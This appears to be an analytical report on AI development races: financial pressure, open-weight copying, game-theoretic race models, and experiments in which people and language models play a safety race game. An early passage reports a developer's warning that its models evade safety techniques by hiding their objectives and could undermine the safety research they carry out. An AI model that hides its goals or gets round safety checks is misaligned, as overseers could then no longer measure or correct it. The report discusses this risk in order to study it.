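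It is less clear how much the spending has improved safety. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, which it says misaligned behaviour could undermine. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so such warnings are not estimates of how likely the problems are. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic understates the danger in the filing.

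Even a rich company has too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. If so, Anthropic could not pay for the damage either. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, and other people would bear the rest.

### Cheap and safe: staying behind the frontier

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how a cheap model can be fairly safe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with roughly a thirteenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, which was released two days later. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still performed worse than o3, an older closed model that OpenAI had not placed in its high-risk category. This is a better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals, because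 users can modify the model after its release. The test was cheap for OpenAI partly because it already had the experts, the methods and stronger models to compare with. A start-up would have to pay for more of these itself.

A developer that stays behind the frontier can argue that its model adds little danger if people can already get something equally capable. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the model released before its own. If each of ten releases is 5 percent more capable than the last, no single release changes much, yet the tenth is 63 percent more capable than the model that preceded the first.

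A gap of a few months also may not be enough. K3.1 Pro was behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights, but it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos so that it can block dangerous requests. Whether a delay makes such a model safe depends on what defenders did in the meantime.

### Where safety pays for itself

Safety work sometimes makes a product easier to sell. Stopping agents from deleting customers' files, for instance, makes the agents both safer and more valuable. Matsuoka expects closed models to keep their high prices only where customers need top capability, reliability or compliance, as in high-stakes regulated work.

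That incentive mainly covers harm to the customer. A criminal also wants a reliable model, and the victims of an attack usually aren't the ones paying for the model. Laws or fear of a damaged reputation can give a developer a reason to protect people who aren't its customers, but the prospect of better sales alone often won't.

Followers can copy safety methods as they copy other techniques, and K3.1 Pro's refusals of direct requests suggest that some of these methods have spread. Classifiers are harder to pass on because they protect a model that the developer or a careful company hosts, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

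Removing dangerous material from the training data gives more lasting protection. In 2025, researchers from AISI and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data, using less than 1 percent of the training compute. The model's other abilities did not get measurably worse, and it resisted long attempts to train the missing knowledge back in. However, a user could still supply the information in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can find and fix software flaws already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

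### How investors' money affects speed

Investors pay for much of the leading companies' safety work, but they do so because they expect the companies to grow. OpenAI depends on investors more than Anthropic does. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives the figures for the second and third quarters of 2026. The "adjusted" losses leave out some items, and the last column adds the adjusted losses to revenue.

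| OpenAI | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

OpenAI's revenue grew by 49 percent and its spending by 24 percent. If both continued at those rates, it would break even in about a year. If revenue grew only as fast as spending, the losses would keep growing, and OpenAI would need ever more money from investors. Bloomberg, as summarised by Dina, attributes the third-quarter growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents. So a delayed model could reduce OpenAI's sales and make it harder to raise the money that covers its losses.

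Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million, though the two companies count revenue differently. The pressure on it to grow comes more from its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, or nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over several years, but Anthropic can hardly make them without much higher sales. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down alone.

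Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from impatient shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily replace managers who delay a model for safety. But during a delay, the company would still have to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

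OpenAI and Anthropic made different decisions about going public. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026, saying the company had a lot to do on safety and could do it while private (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the same day that AI development needed to slow down. Yet *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) soon reported that Anthropic was still likely to go public that year. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any company in history (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

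OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that safety outweighed money. In the quarter before Altman's announcement, the company's revenue fell behind Anthropic's for the first time and it lost about $1.50 for every dollar it earned, so it may have been a poor time to sell shares regardless of safety.

It is also unclear whether a company is freer to be careful if it goes public or stays private. Albergotti (2026) notes in *The real reason not to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic both began as research laboratories without pressure from Wall Street analysts. A listed company must publish results every quarter, so investors quickly notice if a late model hurts sales. But OpenAI's private investors want growth too, and the money from a share sale can pay for delays. A share sale the size of Anthropic's would cover more than seven quarters of losses at OpenAI's third-quarter rate.

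### What money can buy and what takes time

A company can speed up safety work by hiring more people, but only the part that they can do at the same time. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law:

time needed = work that must happen in order + (work that teams can share ÷ number of teams)

Suppose a model needs six weeks of work that must happen in order and 100 weeks of work that teams can share. Ten teams would finish it in 16 weeks, and 50 teams would finish it in eight for about the same total wages. However many teams work on it, the model will take at least six weeks.

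Some work has to happen in order because each step depends on the one before. If testers find a serious flaw, the developer has to retrain the model and have it tested again. Each full trial of an agent meant to work alone for a week takes at least a week. And when a company shares a model early with defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the defenders need time to find flaws in their software, write fixes and get users to install them.

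| Kind of safety effort | What more money buys | What it can't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for known dangers | More tests at the same time | A way to skip retesting after a fix |
| Screening requests | Computing power, at about 1 percent extra | Control over weights that people have downloaded |
| Restricting access | Cover for the lost sales | Customers who have moved to a rival |
| Giving defenders a head start | People and AI models to find and fix flaws | Instant installation by every user |
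| Securing weights | Engineers, guards and safer hardware | Reliable protection from the most capable states |
| Checking for hidden objectives | Researchers and experiments | A method that nobody has invented yet |

AI may let companies save time by spending money in more of these cases. If models can do safety research, a company can get more of it by buying chips, without waiting to find and train experts. Anthropic already does this on a growing scale. But its researchers have to check work done by the same kind of system they are trying to understand, which also takes time.

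When the replication lag is short, the hardest work to protect is work whose steps must be done in sequence. Anthropic could employ 500 testers for a year at $500,000 each for less than two days' revenue. But if open-weight developers will match a model's hacking skills four months after its release, Anthropic can buy defenders a fifth month only by spending the money on delaying the release, and only if those developers can't match the skills without seeing the model.

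## What do formal models of AI races predict when rivals can copy?

In formal models of AI races, copying can either speed up the leading companies or slow them down. A close rival gives the leader more reason to cut back on safety, but the leader has less to gain from being first if rivals will soon copy its work. These models are mathematical games in which each company makes the best choice for itself given what the others are doing. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no company would gain by changing on its own.

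### Why teams trim safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score finishes first:

score = c − s

A team's safety level is the chance that its AI, if it wins, works without causing a disaster. More safety lowers the team's score because precautions slow it down. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

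Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so trimming brings a gain of ε × se/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost:

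se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With two teams, and with μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both teams choose full safety.

When the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Call the lead over the second team Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That would be worth about s − Δ to it, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The second team therefore gives up as long as:

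s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, so s ≤ Δ/e

The leader picks the highest safety level that still keeps the second team out, which is Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's lead. If e is 1, a leader has a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster with a lead of 0.4 but only a 10 percent chance with a lead of 0.1.

Copying may reduce the enmity e as well as the lead Δ, which would weaken this support for the fear that a short replication lag endangers safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a version of the model in which the winner promises to give away part of its profits. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values half as much as its own profits, losing becomes less bad compared with winning, and the effective enmity falls by a third. A leader with a lead of 0.4 would then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Copying could have a similar effect because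 it also lets the losers share in the winner's success.

If copying halves both the lead (Δ) and the enmity (e), safety stays the same, so the timing of the copying matters. A rival that can copy only a finished model gets a share of the reward after the race is over, which lowers e. Real followers also use the copy to reach the next model sooner, which narrows Δ in the next race.

### More companies and a shared danger

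Open-weight models could also affect the race by bringing in more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

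Publishing weights may not have this effect. Most businesses that download a model only want to use it, not build AGI. A new developer that does want to compete usually brings its own money and chips, so total resources grow along with the number of competitors.

In the model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of companies. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few companies, extra resources may make the race safer because each can do more safety work alongside its capability research. By the same logic, losing revenue to open models could slow the companies down but make the resulting AI less safe if there are few of them. If there are many, it could make the race both slower and safer.

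When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a company even if it stayed out, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

In a simplified version of the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the company that deploys first gets a prize V, the company that deploys second gets a smaller prize S, and both bear the same expected damage from a catastrophe. The advantage of going first is therefore V − S. Because the damage cancels out, it gives neither company a reason to wait, however large it is.

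That conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that S is close to zero, so the winner takes nearly everything. This doesn't hold for present-day AI, because followers can sell something similar within months. The pressure to deploy first weakens as S approaches V, which is why Tan recommends sharing the prize. The second is that a company can't reduce the danger by waiting, because its rival will go ahead regardless. If one company's restraint might persuade the other to hold back, the damage no longer cancels out.

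### Can companies restrain each other?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

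The companies can race at top speed or pace themselves, which here means advancing only as fast as safety research does. If the risk has a constant rate λ whenever models are ahead of safety, the possible equilibria are:

- only racing, if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β)
- either racing or pacing, if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α
- pacing but not unconditional racing, if λ is above (1 − g)α.

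With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research moving at half the companies' top speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company that waits for it gives up less growth.

In the middle range, each company holds back only because cheating would lead its rival to race too. This works well if the rival notices cheating immediately, but companies finish models before they release them, so a company can race in secret. If it does so for a time L, it gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of development while doing safety research, as a fraction of full speed. If that speed were one half, a delay of about 114 days, like the one before Fable 5's release, would let a company gain the equivalent of 57 days of full-speed development before its rival noticed.

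The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula and example values, with a constant risk and a discount rate of 3. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Rate of disaster when models are ahead of safety | Can both companies keep pacing? | Longest delay they can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | None |
| 0.6 | Yes, if cheating shows quickly | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Yes, even if it shows slowly | 0.61 |
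| 1.0 or more | Yes | Any |

The economists suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their unreleased models.

Their model doesn't include copying. A company that cheats keeps its lead forever, because its rival can't go faster than top speed. If the rival could copy, the lead would shrink once the secret AI model came out, and the company would gain less from cheating. A short replication lag might therefore help companies restrain each other, though it would have little effect on AI models they never release.

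Restraint also becomes harder to enforce if a company can't restart after stopping, because it can no longer threaten to race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models this case.

### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about openness. With two teams and with μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability to 67 percent when everybody does. A team that sees a close rival cuts safety, and these cuts outweigh the caution of teams with a comfortable lead. The conclusions differ because their teams choose only once, and seeing a rival's progress can help deter cheating only if a company can respond to it later.

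A company may also reveal its progress without meaning to. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Mythos could find serious software flaws, competitors also learned that it had built a model with that ability. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a company that has evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival may respond by starting its next training run sooner. The rival does this only if the chance to close a valuable lead outweighs the danger that the warning confirms.

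Companies with the most progress have the most to lose by publishing a warning about a danger, so they stay silent more often. This limits how often the rival speeds up after a warning. If the rival always sped up, many of the advanced companies would stay silent, and most of the remaining warnings would come from companies that weren't worth chasing. If the only reward for publishing a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both companies, voluntary warnings make an accident less likely on balance. Paying companies to report dangers can undo this benefit, because some would then publish even when the extra racing did more harm than the warning prevented.

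It is hard to tell how often this happens. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### What would make a racing company wait a month?

Gan quantifies the pressure to hurry by modeling a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that devote less of their computing power to capability research take longer to reach the end of this period, but safety research continues in the meantime and makes later models less dangerous.

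This model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if one hasn't happened already. H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ (here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity). V is how much H falls if every company takes one month longer.

Imagine three companies that are exactly level, one of which is considering a month's delay. The delay costs it something in two ways.

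1. Its reward arrives a month later. At a discount rate r of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year, this makes the reward worth 0.25 percent less.
2. It is less likely to win the commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. For a company with a one-in-three chance, a month is worth about κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth three times what each company will have whether it wins or not. Losing 1.7 points of the chance to win it therefore costs the company 2.5 percent of its expected reward.

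In general, the second cost is κ(N−1)π/N, where N is the number of companies and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end, here one half. Altogether, a month's delay costs the company 2.75 percent.

The benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, but since only one company in N has slowed, total hazard falls by only V/N. The company accepts the delay if:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle for a racing company:

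V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

If a common rule slows all three companies together, none of them loses ground to a rival, and hazard falls by the full V. The delay is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent. When the companies race, the threshold is 8.3 percent, 33 times as high. Of those 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 come from the same discounting, 0.50 arise because a company that slows down protects its rivals without compensation, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

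Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A racing company would wait a month only if a month's delay by all three companies would lower that chance to about 73 percent. Under a rule common to all three, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
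| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with speed no help in winning | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Each company's computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold. The common rule's 0.06 percent is then more than the company's entire supply at the start, which makes the figure less extreme than it looks.

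Gan assumes that companies spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses κ to produce that result, so the numbers aren't evidence that real companies are racing this hard. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the companies choose to spend half their computing power on capability research.

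### What happens if everyone publishes everything?

Gan calculates that if every company published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. They would share a single frontier, so a company that did more research would move its rivals forward as much as itself. It could not improve its odds of winning, and the 7.5 percent from the contest would disappear.

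The 0.50 percent disappears as well, which lowers the hurdle to r. When each company has its own frontier, it gets the full benefit of arriving sooner while its rivals bear part of the added danger. With one shared frontier, a company's research brings everyone's reward forward slightly and adds slightly to everyone's risk. The two effects shrink in the same proportion, so each company makes the same trade-off as it would under a common rule.

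Actual releases of open-weight models are a long way from this. They come late, and a company keeps its head start until they do. In Gan's formula, a lead of m months multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^(0.075 × m):

| Head start | Odds against one rival multiplied by | Chance of beating two level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33% |
| 4 months | e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 | 40% |
| 12 months | e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 | 55% |

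If copying limited every company's lead to four months, the most a company could gain by racing would be an increase from 33 to 40 percent. A leader would have no reason to extend a four-month lead, but the first month of lead would be worth as much as before, so companies that were level would still want to get ahead of each other.

Companies also keep much of their research private, even when they publish a model's weights. Gan's result requires everyone to publish, including the leader, so it doesn't apply when Moonshot releases a model's weights and Anthropic keeps its latest findings private.

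Published findings also reach companies in other countries, which the model leaves out. If American companies shared everything with one another, they would stop competing among themselves but might race harder against Chinese developers, who could read the same work and keep their own findings secret.

### What does copying take away?

Even when open-weight models don't remove every lead, they can change how hard companies race by reducing what the companies earn. In Gan's model, the effect depends on which earnings they reduce. Each company can expect some value from its business even if it loses the race, plus a chance at the prize for leading the industry. Gan varies the prize's share of the total only as a check on the results, but the same figures can represent different effects of copying.

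| Effect of copying | Prize's share of industry value | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Makes the prize two-thirds smaller | 25% | 8% | 49% |
| Makes the rest of the business two-thirds smaller | 75% | 95% | 81% |

If followers can soon offer whatever the winner has, winning is worth less and the companies slow down. But if followers mainly undercut older and cheaper models, a company that doesn't lead earns much less, so winning matters more and the companies race harder. The second case is probably more realistic for now, because open-weight developers usually match a model when its successor is out or nearly ready, and customers who need the best model still pay a high price for it.

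Open-weight models could also create a new contender for the prize. In the earlier table, adding a fourth racing company raises the share of computing power used for research from 50 to 95 percent. In that calculation, the newcomer is as capable as the others and has as much computing power, which isn't true of any open-weight developer today.

### How fast does a copying follower catch up?

All of these calculations treat copying as something that happens or doesn't. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, instead lets a follower learn gradually from the leader, in a model of two rival countries:

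follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term is what the follower gains by copying. It is proportional to the gap, so the follower gains less as it catches up. δ is about 0.11, so copying closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month.

In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. If the leader paused, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice the leader's original lead. It would take about eight months at its starting speed, but it slows down as the gap narrows.

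Gan took the 12-month figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's scenario and calculated how much copying they imply, so the 12 months is not a finding about real AI companies. Two followers with the same lag can pose very different threats. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because it relies less on copying.

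A follower's own research also limits how far the leader can slow down. If that research progresses faster than the leader's, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes the race first.

The time to catch up gets shorter during a long pause because both countries keep adding chips. If both kept to an agreement for two years, a follower that then secretly restarted would need less than six months to reach the leader, which would leave the leader less time to notice and respond. In the example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

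### One company's restraint

In the three-company model, one company acting alone reduces the chance of catastrophe less than a common rule would. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, its two rivals still compete with each other and cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three companies made the same cut. A milder cut to 10 percent lowers the chance to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did the same.

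UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a convincing promise by one company to go slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. When one of three roughly level companies holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company has anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't react when one company holds back slightly.

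A promise by all three companies to slow down wouldn't last either without enforcement. At the pace set by the common rule, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent to the industry, far below the 8.3 percent each company would demand on its own, so each would gain by breaking the promise.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race but could make it safer. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent.

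The chance of catastrophe would fall further if the companies didn't also speed up. Once safety research has reduced the danger, each month of delay prevents less harm, so companies raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. They also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63 percent if companies kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

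### Older research on copying and innovation

*Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should release small open versions of their models, cites a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Because others can copy an invention, its inventor gets only part of the benefit and invests less than would be best for society. By this reasoning, a shorter replication lag should slow frontier development. Leaving accidents aside, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a small improvement in capability is worth 17 percent more to society than to the company that makes it.

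But competition can also spur a company to innovate. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four other economists argued that when companies are level, fierce competition leaves them with small profits, so each invests to escape it by getting ahead. Companies far behind have little reason to catch up if doing so would only bring them into a market with small profits. Using data on British companies, the economists found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell.

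For AI, this suggests that the length of the lag matters. If rivals could copy an advance at once, a company couldn't escape competition by making one, and Arrow's effect would dominate. If copying takes several months, a company can still earn a good profit before its rivals catch up, and may hurry to its next model when they do. The theory also suggests that open-weight models add less pressure to speed up than people fear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already close competitors, so they would have a strong reason to get ahead of one another even if no open-weight model were near the frontier.

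### What the models leave out

Gan's model can't test whether companies that lose revenue spend less on safety. Its companies receive their whole reward at the end of the race, and they keep safety research at a fixed share of computing power, so losing customers can't lead them to cut that share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let companies choose between speed and safety. In their model, losing resources slows companies down, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

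A developer may also invest in safety because customers will pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. An agency suffers if the chatbot gives travelers bad legal advice, so it will pay more for a safer model. The developer gets only part of the benefit and may therefore invest too little.

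A free open-weight model would lower the price the agencies are willing to pay for the developer's model, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the developer's reason to improve safety. If the two sides split the gain from the deal in fixed proportions, the developer still receives the same share of any further gain from making its model safer, as long as the agencies keep buying from it. Tsoy considers only everyday mistakes, not catastrophes.

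Nearly all of these models also assume that companies calculate their interests correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments with human players, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), can test this assumption.

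## What do people do when they play an AI race in an experiment?

People who played an AI race for money chose fast, unsafe development in a little over half of their moves, and they chose it more often when their rival had just done so. This is some evidence that a close competitor can weaken caution. But players could not copy a rival's progress, and no experiment seems to have given people both a choice about safety and a rival who copies them after a delay.

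### The rules

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment online between June 2024 and July 2025 and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants were 28 or 29 years old on average, and 44 percent came from South Africa. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

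Each participant played one company in a race between two. The rules adapt a theoretical game that Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, also use. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. They also earn points, each worth 2 pence:

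| Player's own move | Points if the rival plays safe | Points if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it ends with a probability of 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average (the instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten). The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if the players tie, each gets 50.

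Unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the rival does, but it can cost the winner everything. At the end, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out all earnings from the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The loser never suffers a setback.

Suppose that A and B play with a maximum risk of 60 percent and the race ends after five rounds. In round 1 both play safe, so each earns 1 point and stands at step 1. In round 2, A plays unsafe and B plays safe. A earns 2.4 points and reaches step 2.5, while B earns 0.6 and reaches step 2. If both play safe from then on, A wins by half a step. A played unsafe in one round out of five, so the chance of a setback is 12 percent:

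A's expected earnings = (100 + 6.4) × 0.88 ≈ 93.6 points

B gets 4.6 points. B could instead have answered with an unsafe move in round 3 and drawn level.

| Moves over five rounds | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 55 | 55 |
| A plays unsafe once and B never does | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| A plays unsafe once and B answers once | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Both always play unsafe | 24 | 24 |

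Players are tempted to make the first unsafe move and to answer one with another, but when both make unsafe moves they end up worse off than players who never start. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unanswered unsafe move would raise player A's expected earnings from 55 to 87 points. With a maximum risk of 10 percent there is hardly a dilemma, because in a race of average length two players who are always unsafe expect 61 points each, compared with 59 for two who are always safe.

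### What people did

From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before the experiment. They had expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played.

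The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, after noticing that many people opened with an unsafe move. The difference between 64 and 56 percent is barely statistically significant, and it may partly reflect who took part. The treatments ran one after another, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the players at 10 percent risk but only 23 percent at 60 percent risk. In a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite, the treatments no longer differed significantly.

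The findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers turned to after their predictions had failed. These findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because searching for enough patterns usually turns up a few by chance.

In the main exploratory analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe play. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after the rival played safe would have about a 70 percent chance after the rival played unsafe. The player's own previous move made almost no difference.

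But some pairs may settle into unsafe play while others don't, which would make each player's moves look like a response to the other's. The statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, to test risk appetite, accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline. In that model, the estimated effect of the rival's move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. The player's own previous move becomes the strongest predictor, and people who had just played unsafe were less likely to do so again. So it is plausible that players respond to their rivals, but the size of that response is quite uncertain.

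The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player who was a step ahead was less likely to play unsafe, with a 50 percent chance falling to about 43 percent. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When both had just played unsafe, the same estimates imply that a player who was a step ahead was slightly more likely to play unsafe, at about 55 percent. One likely reason is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so many leaders were already inclined to play unsafe.

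### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models played the same game, each against a copy of itself. It compares the records of 60 players per model with those of 340 people. The table shows how often each played unsafe in the first five rounds, and which factor carried the most weight in a statistical model trained to predict the next unsafe move.

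| Player | Unsafe moves | Most important predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's previous move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's previous move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's previous move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

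The entry for Opus 5 is a judgement call. The rival's previous move nominally scored highest, but Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy doing the same, so the rival's move only reflected the level of risk.

People varied far more than any one model did. When the researchers sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play, people's records appeared in all of them, while Opus 5's appeared in only two. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but it played differently, with moves that depended little on what its rival had done. The statistical model predicted people only slightly better than guessing would, even though the rival's previous move supplied nearly half of the statistical model's predictive weight.

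Instructing a model to play the most risk-loving character instead of the most cautious one raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's own appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues thoroughly tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The stronger models may have done better.

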